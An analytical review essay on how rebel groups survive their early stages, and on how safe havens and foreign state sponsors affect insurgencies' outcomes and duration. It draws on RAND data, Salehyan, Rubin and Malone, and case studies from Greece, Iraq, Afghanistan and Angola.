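Officials can see a rebel group's first attacks even if no villager talks. Lewis and Rangazas (2025) argue in *Political Entrepreneurs or Bandits* that officials often see these attacks but mistake them for ordinary crime. In remote areas, armed groups of every kind rob police posts, extort money and kill local officials, so a rebel raid looks like any other robbery if nobody claims responsibility. These groups need weapons, and a small attack lets them learn how the state responds at little risk.

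Chasing every gang into the hills is also expensive, and most gangs never threaten the government, so it often makes sense for a poor state to do little about any one robbery, even though this will occasionally let a future insurgency survive. Governments presumably also prefer to call rebels "bandits" because admitting to a rebellion makes them look weak. In northern Mozambique, for instance, the authorities at first dismissed months of unclaimed attacks by Islamist insurgents as crime.

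Slow starts like this are common. In worldwide data from the political scientist Iris Malone, cited by Lewis and Rangazas, about 42 per cent of the groups that went on to fight a large civil war began with at least one year with fewer than 25 battle deaths. In Lewis's own data on Africa, only about 11 per cent of rebel groups formed within a year of a nearby protest, so watching for public unrest would have given governments little warning of most of them.

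One of their cases, Castro's campaign in Cuba, fits their argument poorly because he made no secret of his aims. He landed in December 1956 with about 80 men and soon had fewer than 20. A local bandit leader, Crescencio Pérez, introduced the rebels to the peasants of the Sierra Maestra mountains. In early 1957 they raided the property of the rich, extorted money and burned sugar fields. They attacked a remote army post at La Plata for its weapons but did not publicise their victory, and the army took more than a month to acknowledge it. Batista's government claimed that Castro had died in the landing, and one army commander told journalists that only outlaws remained in the mountains. The government acted on these claims by withdrawing the special troops it had sent to hunt him.

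Still, confusion was only part of the reason for the delay. The New York Times had published an interview with Castro in the mountains, so Batista had good reason to doubt that Castro was dead. Batista was also busy with urban guerrillas, who seemed the more pressing threat, and he didn't commit large forces against Castro until mid-1958.

In all 15 conflicts that Lewis and Rangazas examine, the rebels became strong enough to fight a substantial campaign. Future rebels often passed for bandits, but these cases can't show whether this improved their chances, because they don't include groups that also looked like bandits and were destroyed anyway. Lewis and Rangazas leave that comparison to later work.

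Their argument is also in slight tension with Lewis's earlier argument that rebels want credit for their victories. The two can both be right if villagers know who raided the police post and the government doesn't, but a new group may find that hard to arrange.

### Ties among the founders

Paul Staniland's *Networks of Rebellion* (2014) also traces the fate of rebel groups to social networks, but starts with the founders' networks. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies, in *Report available for Paul Staniland lecture*, summarises his question as why some groups stay cohesive under adversity while others fail. He argues that founders build on ties they had before the war, for instance in a party or a religious movement. Ties among organisers from different places help them run a single organisation, and ties to local communities help them recruit and control fighters. A group with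 both kinds can take heavy losses without falling apart. If a group's leaders trust each other but have few local roots, the government can cripple the group by removing those leaders. If a group has deep local roots but weak ties among its leaders, its factions tend to feud.

From this, one would expect FOBA's leaders to quarrel or its units to act independently. The interviews that Larson and Lewis report contain a little evidence of that. Villagers in different places disagreed about who led FOBA, and one local leader thought its objectives kept changing. But many people blamed leaks for its defeat. FOBA's founders also had much the same background as the UPA's, since many had served in Obote's army. So in the first months, the ties among neighbours seem to have mattered more than the ties among founders.

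Staniland's argument is more useful for explaining how the UPA ended. By 1991 more and more of its fighters were surrendering, often because they had been promised a place in the army or the government. They told the army what they knew. Villagers had also changed sides. A senior officer recalled that once people trusted the army "they were like computers" and could easily identify the rebels.

Larson and Lewis describe their work as building on Staniland's, and much of the apparent disagreement disappears if the two explain different stages. A group has to escape early discovery before anything seriously tests its cohesion. The stages overlap, however, because founders need a trusted contact in a village before they can start a favourable rumour there. Researchers would have to measure both kinds of tie in all 16 groups to find out how much each contributes.

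### Stronger states

Lewis's argument about weak states also implies that a strong state may see few new rebel groups even if it seldom has to destroy one. Where the government has informers everywhere, most people who might start a rebellion expect it to catch them, so they never try.

Uganda offers a rough test, because its government became much better informed while the terrain and the president stayed the same. By 2020 President Museveni had put a security representative in every village, and no rebel groups were operating in the country. According to *Kinship and insurgency*, Lewis attributed the absence of rebels largely to this intelligence network, though she added that Uganda had become very repressive, with few civil liberties. Other things also changed over those decades, so the network may not be the full explanation.

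Lewis and Rangazas expect the few groups that form in stronger states to be better organised from the start and to escalate faster. They compare two wars in the Ethiopian region of Tigray. In the 1970s the region was remote and full of bandits, and the rebellion began with several years of small-scale fighting. By 2020 the state monitored the area far more closely, and a highly organised Tigrayan faction of the former national military went to war with the state almost at once. The contrast fits their expectation, but two wars aren't enough to establish it.

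Douek objects that Lewis studied only weak states, which are prone to rebellion anyway. This is a fair criticism of any general claim about why rebellions happen. It is a weaker objection to her comparison of groups within Uganda, since they all faced the same state.

Secrecy should matter at least as much to a new group in a strong state as in a weak one, because the police can act faster on a tip. Neighbours' silence probably protects the group less, since the police can also find people through phone records, cameras and agents inside the group. But even a strong state can be poorly informed about particular places. Lewis quotes the political scientist Russell Hardin's remark that Northern Ireland might have avoided 25 years of violence if someone had stopped the first few IRA cells. Those cells survived even though Britain had far more police and intelligence officers than Uganda.

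## What safe havens do for rebels

Secrecy protects a rebel group mainly while it is small. Once it has hundreds of fighters, the government usually knows roughly who they are and where they operate, and the group's survival depends more on having a place the army can't reach. Byman, Chalk and colleagues concluded in an earlier RAND study, *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, that such a place is essential to the success of any guerrilla movement.

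Besides rest and training, a haven keeps the group's leaders safe and gives it a place to store weapons and plan attacks. Rebels may be unable to do some of this at home. Iraqi Shi'ites who opposed Saddam Hussein trained in Iran because he controlled Iraq too tightly for them to do it there. A haven also lets rebels choose when to fight. Kashmiri militants often stayed in Pakistan until the weather and local politics favoured an attack across the border.

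Byman and colleagues compare two movements that fought South Africa's apartheid government. The African National Congress could train and rest in Mozambique. The Pan-African Congress had no haven abroad where it could recover from fighting a very capable army. Byman and colleagues think this partly explains why the African National Congress did better, though the two movements differed in many other ways.

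### Why losses stop adding up

An army that wins a skirmish wants to chase the survivors before they can recover, but it usually has to stop if they cross a border. Salehyan (2010), in *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict*, points out that sending troops, aircraft or even shells after them violates the neighbour's sovereignty, and that the government lacks a dense network of informants on the other side. The standard method of counterinsurgency is to clear an area of rebels, hold it and win over its residents. A government can't do any of this on another state's land without that state's help.

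Suppose a band of 600 fighters loses 100 a month in combat and recruits 50. It will be gone in a year. If it can spend every second month across the border, losing nobody and still recruiting 50, it makes up the net loss of 50 from the month before. The band then stays between 550 and 600 fighters, even though the army inflicts the same losses in each month of fighting.

Governments sometimes attack havens abroad, at the risk of a second war. Rwanda twice invaded neighbouring Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) in the 1990s because Hutu rebels were based there. The second invasion drew in several other African armies. Salehyan examined the major rebel groups active since 1990 and found that a haven across a border most often led to a direct dispute between the two states.

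Cooperation was less common, but it can work. Rebels from north-eastern India used Bhutan as a refuge for years while Bhutan tried to talk them into leaving. In December 2003 the Bhutanese army attacked their camps with considerable Indian help, in its first military action for 140 years.

### How often rebels with a haven won

RAND sorted its 89 wars by whether the rebels had a haven and whether the host state provided it willingly. The last two columns below are calculated from RAND's counts.

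| Type of haven | Government won | Mixed | Government lost | Ongoing | Rebel share of decisive cases | Rebel share of concluded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 of 16 (19%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Involuntary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Voluntary | 12 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 20 of 32 (63%) | 20 of 42 (48%) |

Rebels with a voluntary haven won more than three times as often as rebels with none, whichever way the shares are calculated. If havens made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the decisive cases would arise by chance less than one time in 100. The correlation is one of the firmer ones in RAND's data, but factors other than chance could still make it misleading.

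Connable and Libicki give rebels without a haven a "one-in-seven" chance of winning, but that figure includes wars with mixed outcomes. Among wars with a decisive outcome, these rebels won nearly one in five.

The involuntary row has only six decisive cases, so reclassifying one rebel victory as a government win would cut the rebels' share from 50 to 33 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for three wins out of six runs from about 12 to 88 per cent, which rules out few plausible values.

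### A place to hide or a friendly government

Connable and Libicki nevertheless infer from that row that a haven may matter less as a safe place than as a sign that a foreign state is helping in other ways, since rebels with an involuntary haven did no better than average. RAND's summary of the study goes further, saying that a haven improves the rebels' chances "only if it is provided voluntarily". The data offer some support for this. Of the 14 rebel movements with an involuntary haven, five had no outside support and three had only a little, and rebels without a sponsor rarely won.

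To find out whether a haven helps when the host is unwilling, we should compare rebels who had an involuntary haven with those who had none. The average for all rebels is the wrong comparison, because they won 48 per cent of decisive cases largely thanks to the many who had a voluntary haven. Rebels with an involuntary haven won 50 per cent of decisive cases and 30 per cent of concluded ones, against 19 and 14 per cent for rebels with no haven. This suggests that a haven helps even when the host would rather be rid of the rebels. The evidence is weak, since a gap that large in decisive cases would appear by chance about one time in six, but the table gives no good reason to think that involuntary havens are worthless.

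A better test would compare willing hosts that armed and paid the rebels with willing hosts that merely let them stay. If letting them stay helped nearly as much, safety itself would account for most of the benefit. Connable and Libicki found many hosts that only tolerated rebels but counted all of these havens as voluntary, so their figures can't be used to make this comparison.

Internal havens also count against the idea that a haven is mainly a sign of a sponsor, because rebels can have one without a foreign government's help. The Chinese communists survived the Long March, their retreat of 1934 and 1935, by reaching a remote base inside China. Peru's Shining Path also took refuge in its own country's mountains and jungle. RAND judges that internal havens are perhaps as valuable as voluntary ones abroad. However, this judgement must come from the case histories, since RAND's table has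 no row for internal havens. Rebels whose only refuge was inside the country are presumably in the row for no haven, which has the worst record of the three.

### Rebels across borders

The fullest independent evidence comes from the political scientist Idean Salehyan, who argues that a state's power to police and punish stops at its border, while its opponents can organise on both sides. In one of his examples, Charles Taylor entered Liberia from Côte d'Ivoire on 24 December 1989 with a few dozen men carrying rifles and pistols. President Samuel Doe had thousands of troops, but Taylor's men could retreat across the border while they gathered support among ethnic groups that Doe had alienated. Within months Doe had lost power, and his opponents later killed him.

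Salehyan (2006), in *Rebels Without Borders*, searched press archives and histories of armed conflicts for 291 rebel groups and found that 159 (55 per cent) had used foreign territory, 99 extensively and 60 in a limited or sporadic way. His threshold for a conflict was 25 deaths, far below RAND's. In RAND's larger wars, a higher proportion of rebels had a foreign haven, 60 out of 89 (67 per cent). Havens may help groups grow, or groups that have grown may find it easier to get havens.

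He then asked whether foreign bases prolong wars. For 1,007 country-years of conflict, he scored the rebels' use of foreign territory as 0 (none), 1 (limited) or 2 (extensive), and estimated the chance that the war would continue for another year. He controlled for the country's population, income, political system and ethnic mix, and for how long the war had already lasted. For a typical country in the first year of a war, the estimated chance of another year was 77 per cent with no foreign bases, 89 per cent with limited use and 95 per cent with extensive use.

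If a war's chance of continuing stayed the same every year, the average war would last about four years at 77 per cent, nine at 89 per cent and 20 at 95 per cent. Salehyan published the analysis in the journal World Politics as *Transnational Rebels*, with the same conclusion.

The study measures how long wars last, not who wins them. In RAND's data, governments won very long wars slightly more often than rebels did, so a haven could keep a movement alive for decades without bringing it any closer to victory. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because rebels who survive longer have more time to set up bases abroad. Salehyan used the previous year's score for bases, but it is so closely correlated with the current year's (0.95) that this does little to show whether the bases came first. Because he could identify foreign bases only once a war was under way, he couldn't test directly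 whether they help rebels to start one.

A different comparison partly avoids these problems. Using 1,043 observations of ethnic minorities between 1980 and 2000, Salehyan compared groups concentrated along an international border with the rest. Some anti-government violence occurred in 42 per cent of the observations of border groups and 17 per cent of the others. The difference remained after he allowed for economic discrimination, the political system and the presence of ethnic kin in other countries. Ethnic groups rarely move to a border to find a sponsor, so rebellion is unlikely to explain where they live. But border regions are often remote, and the state may be weaker there, which could also explain some of the difference.

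His results also bear on the difference between willing and unwilling hosts. A civil war in a neighbouring country, which usually means a government that can't control its territory, doubled the yearly risk of a new conflict from 1.5 to 3 per cent, but had no clear effect on how long a conflict lasted. Refugees prolonged wars when they were in a neighbouring state that was a rival of their home government. When they were in a state with its own civil war, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Perhaps rebels can get started with only a weak neighbour but last longer with the help of a rival state. This would fit RAND's view that a willing host is more useful to rebels. However, civil wars also spread for other reasons, such as weapons and experienced fighters crossing borders.

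Salehyan also expects havens to make peace harder to negotiate, because the government can't see how strong the rebels are or check that they have disarmed. This may delay settlements without preventing them. In RAND's table, 24 per cent of concluded wars had a mixed outcome, both among those with a voluntary haven and among those with none.

### Greece, 1945 to 1949

Connable and Libicki think it is easier to connect losing a haven with defeat than having one with victory, and their main example is Greece. The Greek Communist Party tried to take power by force after the Second World War, and its army relied on Yugoslavia and, to a lesser extent, Albania and Bulgaria. Yugoslavia let the army open a training camp at Bulkes in spring 1946, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Guerrilla War Communists Lost* (1963). A historical survey in Small Wars Journal also lists field hospitals, supply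 depots and centres for replacing lost fighters.

In 1948 the Greek army several times drove the rebels out of their mountain bases. Each time, the rebels crossed the border, regrouped, returned and dug in elsewhere. In July 1949 Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, announced that he was closing his country's border with Greece. By the end of August organised resistance in Greece was over. The guerrillas admitted defeat over their radio station that autumn, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Defeat of Greek Guerrillas* (1949).

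The sequence doesn't prove the cause, because two other things had changed. The rebels had given up hit-and-run raids and begun to hold ground like a regular army, which suited an opponent with aircraft and artillery. The Greek army had also become much better. It had grown from about 90,000 to nearly 200,000 men, with American weapons and advisers, while the rebels had around 20,000. In January 1949 the army came under a single respected commander, Alexander Papagos. Earlier in the war, troops had orders not to leave their posts even to save a neighbouring town. Under Papagos they cleared one district at a time and cut off the escape routes before attacking.

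In *The Communist Army of Greece, 1947-1949*, Haase (1976) disputes that the border closure decided the war. He blames the communists' defeat partly on their switch to conventional fighting, which required far more popular support than they had. Above all, he blames the party for reviving its call for an independent Macedonia, which to most Greeks meant giving away part of the country.

The timing partly supports him. The rebels were already on the defensive by early summer, before Tito spoke. Tito's aid had also been shrinking since he broke with Stalin in 1948 and the Greek party sided with Moscow. The Spectator (1949) noted that he had not actively encouraged the rebels for a year. Time magazine reported that the aid had diminished but not stopped, and that Tito had said only that the frontier would be "gradually closed".

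But the causes were connected. The rebel commander, Markos Vafiades, wanted to keep the Yugoslav crossings and bases, and Time reported that this was partly why the party removed him. His rival, Nikos Zachariades, was loyal to Moscow and was the main advocate of a regular army. The U.S. Naval Institute reads the Macedonian pledge of January 1949 as an attempt to please Bulgaria now that the rebels had lost Yugoslavia. If so, losing the haven partly caused the political mistake that Haase blames.

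The best evidence that the border mattered is the contrast between 1948 and 1949. The rebels lost mountain bases in 1948 and returned. In August 1949 the army took the strongholds of Vitsi and Grammos within three weeks, and the rebels never came back in strength. However, the army was also stronger in 1949, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the border. The survivors could still retreat into Albania, but they no longer had the food, ammunition and money that had come through Yugoslavia. Greece therefore fits RAND's suggestion that the sponsor matters more than the shelter. More generally, *Civil War Termination* (2013) examined 30 randomly chosen cases and found that wars commonly ended because foreign support arrived or left.

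### Anbar, 2004 to 2008

The most important havens in western Iraq were inside the country. Al Qaeda in Iraq, a jihadist group fighting the American occupation and the new Iraqi government, shared control of the city of Fallujah with other insurgents from March to November 2004. American troops could not enter the city all summer, and the group used the time to become the leading insurgent organisation in Iraq. After the Americans retook Fallujah, the group survived in smaller refuges in Anbar province: empty desert, the shores of Lake Thar Thar, and farmland around Fallujah and the provincial capital, Ramadi.

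Foreign fighters also came through Syria, but RAND doubts that closing that route would have ended the insurgency. Anbar was full of weapons from Saddam Hussein's abandoned bunkers, many insurgents were former soldiers who needed little training, and they could build bombs in a garage. They needed places to hide, rest and plan, but they needed much less from abroad than the Greek communists had.

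In late 2006 local tribes formed militias against the group. The United States sent more troops at about the same time, sealed off Ramadi, raided the rural refuges and spread its soldiers among small outposts. Within a year the group had lost Anbar, and attacks fell steeply.

Connable and Libicki think the loss of these refuges was closely linked to the defeat, but they do not claim it was the cause. Other writers credit the tribal revolt, the extra troops or a change in American tactics, all of which happened within months of each other. These explanations also overlap with the loss of the havens. A refuge in a farmhouse lasts only as long as the neighbours keep quiet, so when the tribes turned against the group, it lost its hiding places as well as its supporters.

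The defeat pushed many of the fighters north to a new haven in Mosul, where they were still active in 2009. Their successor organisation, Islamic State, rebuilt partly in Syria during the civil war there, and by mid-2014 it had captured both Fallujah and Mosul.

### The Taliban, 2001 to 2021

In late 2001 American forces and their Afghan allies destroyed the Taliban's army within a few months. The survivors withdrew to Pakistan, to the city of Quetta and the tribal areas along the border. By 2006 the Taliban had recovered enough to seize several districts of southern Afghanistan. In 2009 their leader, Mullah Omar, and most of his lieutenants were still directing the war from Pakistan.

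The Taliban, with their haven in Pakistan, are probably the clearest modern example of rebels whose losses did not accumulate. They could rest and re-equip there each winter, and recruit among Pashtuns on both sides of the border. When the Americans killed or captured a commander, a successor soon took over. The haven was never perfectly safe, but it was safe enough for the organisation to survive. In 2016 an American drone killed the movement's leader, Akhtar Mansour, inside Pakistan, and the Taliban named a new one within days.

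Pakistan is hard to fit into RAND's categories. Its army fought Taliban units in 2009 while, according to press reports, other parts of the state were still giving the movement money and supplies. RAND called the haven voluntary, "if only locally supported". On that basis it gave the Taliban a theoretical advantage of two to one, although its table shows 20 rebel wins against 12, which is closer to five to three. RAND also said that without Pakistan the Taliban would lose their winter refuge, a main supply centre, recruiting grounds and roughly half of their local political support.

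The Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving. The haven helps explain how the Taliban kept fighting for 20 years after being beaten, but it explains much less about why the Afghan government collapsed when it did. That government depended on American money and air power, and it fell four months after the United States announced that its last troops would leave. If the troops had stayed, the haven might have produced only a longer stalemate. The haven was also not the only reason the Taliban survived, because they had income from drugs and strong support among rural Pashtuns.

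### Were fixed bases a trap?

Mao Zedong held that guerrillas can fight for a time without a rear area but can't last long or grow without bases, and the Vietnamese communists followed him. Che Guevara disagreed, at least in part. He believed that fixed bases lead to stagnation, and his ideal band was always on the move. He warned that rebels on foreign soil should behave as if they were in an enemy camp, even when the host is friendly. But he was less consistent than his reputation suggests, since he also wrote that a strong base of operations must always be preserved.

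Carlos Marighella, a Brazilian communist who wrote a handbook for urban guerrillas, wanted fighters to form small, scattered groups with no rear area and no fixed base except a weapons workshop in a house. Abraham Guillén, another theorist of urban war, saw little need for bases until the last stages of a campaign.

Their followers did badly. Guevara's own campaign in Bolivia failed, and police in São Paulo killed Marighella in 1969 and broke up his organisation over the next few years. In Uruguay the Tupamaros fought in Montevideo without a secure rear area, and the army crushed them in 1972. RAND found that the lack of a haven was debilitating in nearly every urban insurgency. But cities have other disadvantages for rebels, including more police and potential informers, so the lack of a haven may not be the only cause of these failures.

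The critics of fixed bases were right that a base within the army's reach shows the army where to attack. The Greek communists lost their war defending two mountain strongholds, and al Qaeda in Iraq lost Fallujah once the Americans decided to take it. A comfortable refuge can also weaken the people in it. Byman and colleagues attribute the Palestine Liberation Organisation's poor performance against Israel partly to its years of easy living in Lebanon. These are stronger arguments against defending a base to the last, or relying on it too much, than against having somewhere to retreat to.

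Constant movement may also be the right choice for a band too small to defend anything. A nearby border doesn't guarantee success at that stage. In Uganda, FOBA failed even though it operated closer to a border than the more successful UPA did. The lack of a haven becomes a problem when the band tries to grow. The insurgency scholar Bard O'Neill, whose work RAND cites, argued that rebels without a haven next door struggle to turn small raids into a sustained campaign, and must hope that the government is inept and its army loses heart. This happened to Batista's army in Cuba but not to the army in Bolivia.

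## What outside sponsors do for rebels

Many governments that sheltered rebels also armed and paid them. A camp across the border protects fighters, but they still need weapons, food and money when they go back, and a small group may struggle to capture or extort enough of these to fight an army for years.

### What different backers give

In 2001 Byman and colleagues rated how much each kind of backer had contributed to insurgencies, and RAND reprinted the ratings in its 2010 study. States gave significant amounts of money, arms and training, as well as shelter, diplomatic backing and direct military help. Diasporas also gave significant amounts of money, but their other support, and all support from refugees and other non-state groups, was limited or minor. No kind of backer supplied much intelligence.

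Sponsors also differ greatly in how much they give. Irish Americans and Tamils abroad gave moderate sums to the Provisional IRA and the Tamil Tigers, and RAND doubts that the money brought either group much closer to its goals. China sent North Vietnam, which backed the insurgents in the South, about 1.9 million small arms, 560 tanks and 160 aircraft between 1964 and 1975. RAND judges that without Chinese and Soviet aid, the communists could at best have kept up a low-level insurgency.

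### How often supported rebels won

RAND sorted its 89 wars by the outside support the rebels received and counted the wars in which a state sponsor stopped helping before the end. Subtracting those wars from the total for state support gives the first row below. The percentages are calculated from RAND's counts.

| Outside support for rebels | Government won | Mixed | Government lost | Ongoing | Rebel share of decisive cases | Rebel share of concluded cases |
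|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State support that continued | 3 | 5 | 19 | 5 | 19 of 22 (86%) | 19 of 27 (70%) |
| State support that ended | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| All state support | 11 | 12 | 21 | 8 | 21 of 32 (66%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Non-state support only | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| No support | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 of 13 (8%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

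The study's text gives rebels without support three wins out of 18 on one page, but only one win on the next. The table also gives one, which must be correct because only that figure fits the study's total of 26 rebel victories.

According to RAND's summary, rebels with a state sponsor won twice as often as they lost, but those whose sponsor withdrew lost four times as often as they won. The first figure includes the rebels whose sponsors withdrew. Rebels whose sponsors stayed won more than six times as often as they lost. If it made no difference whether the sponsor stayed, a gap this large among conflicts with a clear winner would arise by chance less than one time in 1,000. Rebels who lost their sponsor did about as badly as those who never had one.

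However, the way RAND sorted the wars probably creates part of this gap. If the rebels win in the eighth year, the war counts as one with continued support, even if the sponsor would have given up in the twelfth. A sponsor also has nobody left to help once the army has destroyed the rebels, so in some wars the defeat may have ended the support.

### Do sponsors pick winners?

Sponsors may also back likely winners and drop losers. To find out how sponsors choose, researchers need data on groups that never fought a large war. *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* (Rubin and Malone, 2024) covers armed groups active between 1970 and 2012, most of which stayed small. It counts a group as having reached civil war if the group fought an organised political campaign against the state and the fighting killed at least 25 people in a year. Of the 328 groups with a state sponsor, 169 (52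 per cent) reached civil war, compared with 91 of the 946 groups without one (10 per cent). A group that fought two states counts twice.

Sponsors were more likely to back groups that had a political wing, experienced fighters among their first members, or ethnic kin in a neighbouring state or major power. Experienced fighters and a political wing would also help a group fight without a sponsor.

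Rubin and Malone therefore tested how much information about sponsorship improves predictions based on traits like these. They fitted statistical models to most of the data and checked them against the rest. They mainly scored each model by the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a group that reached civil war than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model using traits of the groups and their regions scored 0.897, and adding sponsorship raised the score only to 0.921. They conclude that sponsorship may not be critical to whether a group fights a civil war.

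Sponsorship may matter more than this suggests, judging by Rubin and Malone's own figures. Adding it to the model reduced the deviance, a measure of how badly the model fits the data, by about 91. If sponsorship added no information, a reduction of 4 or more would occur less than one time in 20. Rubin and Malone nevertheless report that the fit did not improve significantly, which looks like a mistake. The rise in the score is also bigger than it seems, because it closes nearly a quarter of the gap between the simpler model and a perfect one.

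So the traits that attract sponsors explain much of the correlation, but apparently not all of it. The rest may not be causal either, since the dataset doesn't record when sponsorship began. Rubin and Malone cite another count, by Belgin San-Akca, that does record timing. Of its 126 sponsored groups that fought civil wars between 1970 and 2010, 81 (64 per cent) had a sponsor before they passed 25 battle deaths. So in most cases, sponsors weren't just joining a war that had already grown. None of these figures cover which side won.

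*Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham, 2011) found that moderately strong rebel groups were the most likely to receive support. Very weak groups offer a sponsor little in return, and very strong ones have less reason to accept its terms. Support was also more likely when the government had foreign backing. Both patterns could make sponsorship look less useful than it is, because sponsors would pass over some of the rebels most likely to win and would often help others fight well-supplied governments.

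### When a sponsor leaves for its own reasons

Sponsors that leave because of events elsewhere provide a better test, since their departure doesn't depend on how well the rebels are doing. In *Civil War Termination*, Fearon and Laitin looked for such cases in their random sample of wars. In 15 of the 23 wars that had ended, a change in foreign support for either side helped end the fighting. Fearon and Laitin then asked why the outsiders had acted as they did in those 15 wars and in eight that were still going on. They found that the main reasons lay outside the war in 14 cases and within it in six, and were mixed in the other three.

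Mozambique is one of the clearest cases. White-ruled Rhodesia recruited and trained the rebel group Renamo because Mozambique's government was helping Rhodesia's own rebels. When white rule in Rhodesia ended, South Africa took over as sponsor. By 1992 South Africa was dismantling apartheid, and it abandoned Renamo even though the group had gained considerable civilian support. Renamo's leaders saw that they were now weak and accepted a settlement on rather poor terms.

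Western Sahara is a less clear case, because the loss of sponsors was only one of several causes of the rebels' decline. The Polisario Front, which was fighting Morocco for the territory, lost much of its help from Algeria and Libya in the 1980s, largely for reasons unrelated to the war. But Morocco also had American military aid, and in 1987 it completed a defensive wall that stopped the rebels from moving freely between Algeria and the territory.

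Fearon and Laitin call their judgements about motives preliminary, and their theory had predicted that changes in foreign support would end wars. Burma's hill tribes are an exception to the pattern, since they kept fighting after losing American and Thai support. Still, the cases strongly suggest that sponsors sometimes leave before rebels are beaten.

### Longer wars

Like a haven, outside support can prolong a war without deciding it. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, found that wars were less likely to end when outsiders gave the rebels money and guns. They argue that a government can't easily tell how much this support will strengthen the rebels, which makes a settlement harder to reach. Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination*, a summary of the study, reports that wars were less than half as likely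 to end when rebels received money as when they received other kinds of support. Foreign troops shortened wars if they fought for the rebels and lengthened them if they fought for the government.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program has since published a fuller record of who supported whom between 1975 and 2017. Meier, Karlén and colleagues (2023) used it in *External support in armed conflicts* to show that the number of outside supporters had risen sharply and that a growing share of interventions favoured governments.

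Han and Keskin (2025), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, used the same data to study the duration of about 300 episodes of civil war. They counted the pairs of states that backed opposite sides, so two states supporting the government and three supporting the rebels would make six pairs. Each additional pair reduced the rate at which wars ended by about 10 per cent, or by 29 per cent if the two states were already rivals. Support for only one side had no clear effect on duration, but this category combines help for rebels with help for governments, whose effects could cancel out. Long wars also give more states time to join in, which may explain part of the link between competing support and longer wars.

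Secret support is a problem for all of these studies. The World Peace Foundation's *Transnational Conflict in the Horn of Africa* warns that the established datasets undercount foreign involvement in African wars. Some rebels who appear to have fought alone may have had an unrecorded sponsor.

### The sponsor's bargain

A state that sponsors rebels can weaken an enemy without sending its own army. In *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, Salehyan (2010) calls such sponsorship one of the most common strategies states use against their international enemies. The rebels get resources they could not raise themselves.

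The sponsor's main risk is retaliation. Israel has repeatedly used force against neighbours that supported groups fighting it. Sponsors also can't fully control the rebels they pay. In Kashmir, militants backed by Pakistan kept fighting after December 2001, when Pakistan's government was trying to calm tensions with India. States try to keep more control by choosing rebels who share their aims, religion or ethnicity. According to Rubin and Malone, sponsors also often make a group reveal critical information about its organisation.

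Rebels who accept a sponsor's support lose independence. They may have to drop goals the sponsor dislikes, and the sponsor can later use what it knows about them to pressure them. They may also lose support at home if people see them as foreign agents. Rwanda's influence over M23, a rebel group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, damaged the group's reputation in this way.

Rebels can also lose their sponsor's support. O'Neill observed that states rarely give open-ended help for altruistic reasons, and that they often reduce it, end it or change sides when their interests change. Some back one rebel group against its rivals to control the movement. RAND advises states to sponsor rebels only if the state can keep up its support for 10 to 16 years, or wants only a limited short-term result or general disruption. A sponsor that wants only disruption has little reason to help the rebels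 win.

Experts disagree about how early outside help should come. David Galula, a French officer who wrote a standard work on counterinsurgency, thought that support that came too easily would make rebels less self-reliant, and that it should arrive in the middle or later stages. RAND notes that this is only his opinion and that early help may sometimes be best for a proto-insurgency. The surviving Ugandan groups show that a new group can manage without early help, but sponsors sometimes create a group themselves, as Rhodesia did with Renamo.

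### Angola

RAND uses Angola to illustrate how unreliable sponsors can harm rebels. Jonas Savimbi founded the rebel group UNITA in 1966 to fight Portuguese rule. At least a dozen governments helped UNITA before Savimbi's death in 2002, but none committed fully.

China had trained Savimbi and 11 of his men in 1964, but it sent them few weapons, and the Portuguese beat off their first raids. When UNITA cut a railway, it stopped the trade of Zambia, one of its own sponsors. Egypt replaced China as the main supplier in about 1967 but also sent too little. In 1970 UNITA carried out less than 5 per cent of attacks on the Portuguese, and by the mid-1970s it still had only 2,000 to 3,000 fighters.

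A rival movement, the MPLA, had steady Soviet support and took power when the Portuguese left in 1975. South Africa, which was fighting rebels who had a haven in Angola, invaded to help UNITA and the FNLA. In response, the Soviet Union sent the MPLA tanks, rockets and combat aircraft, and Cuba sent thousands of troops. South Africa withdrew, and UNITA soon received less foreign money. The United States and South Africa supported UNITA again later, but UNITA never took the capital.

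The contrast between UNITA and the MPLA is less clear than RAND suggests. The MPLA was already much stronger than UNITA before the Portuguese left, which may be one reason the Soviet Union backed it. From 1975 the MPLA was also the government, so in the later war it had the advantages of a state over a rebel group. The sponsors also responded to one another, so if South Africa had sent more help to UNITA, Cuba and the Soviet Union might have matched it.

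RAND also suggests that Savimbi might have overtaken his rivals if China had backed him fully in 1966. This is possible, but a lot to expect of UNITA, which had only just formed. Unreliable support did at least help it survive. Han and Keskin attribute the war's length to the alternating help that the United States, the Soviet Union, Cuba and South Africa gave the two sides.

### Aid to governments

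Foreign help doesn't seem to have made governments more likely to win. In RAND's data, governments with foreign troops or air support won four wars and lost five. Those given only money or advisers won two and lost four, while those with no significant help won 22 and lost 17.

Governments may be more likely to get foreign troops when they are already in trouble, so this doesn't mean that the troops are useless. Eight of the 17 concluded wars with direct intervention had a mixed outcome (47 per cent), compared with nine of 48 without any help (19 per cent). Governments with direct help lost 29 per cent of concluded wars, compared with 35 per cent for those without any. Foreign troops may have turned some defeats into compromises, but the difference in defeats is too small to establish this. Money and advisers can also work. Colombia received billions of dollars of American aid and, by its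 government's own figures, cut the FARC, its largest guerrilla group, from 17,000 members to 8,000 between 2001 and 2007.

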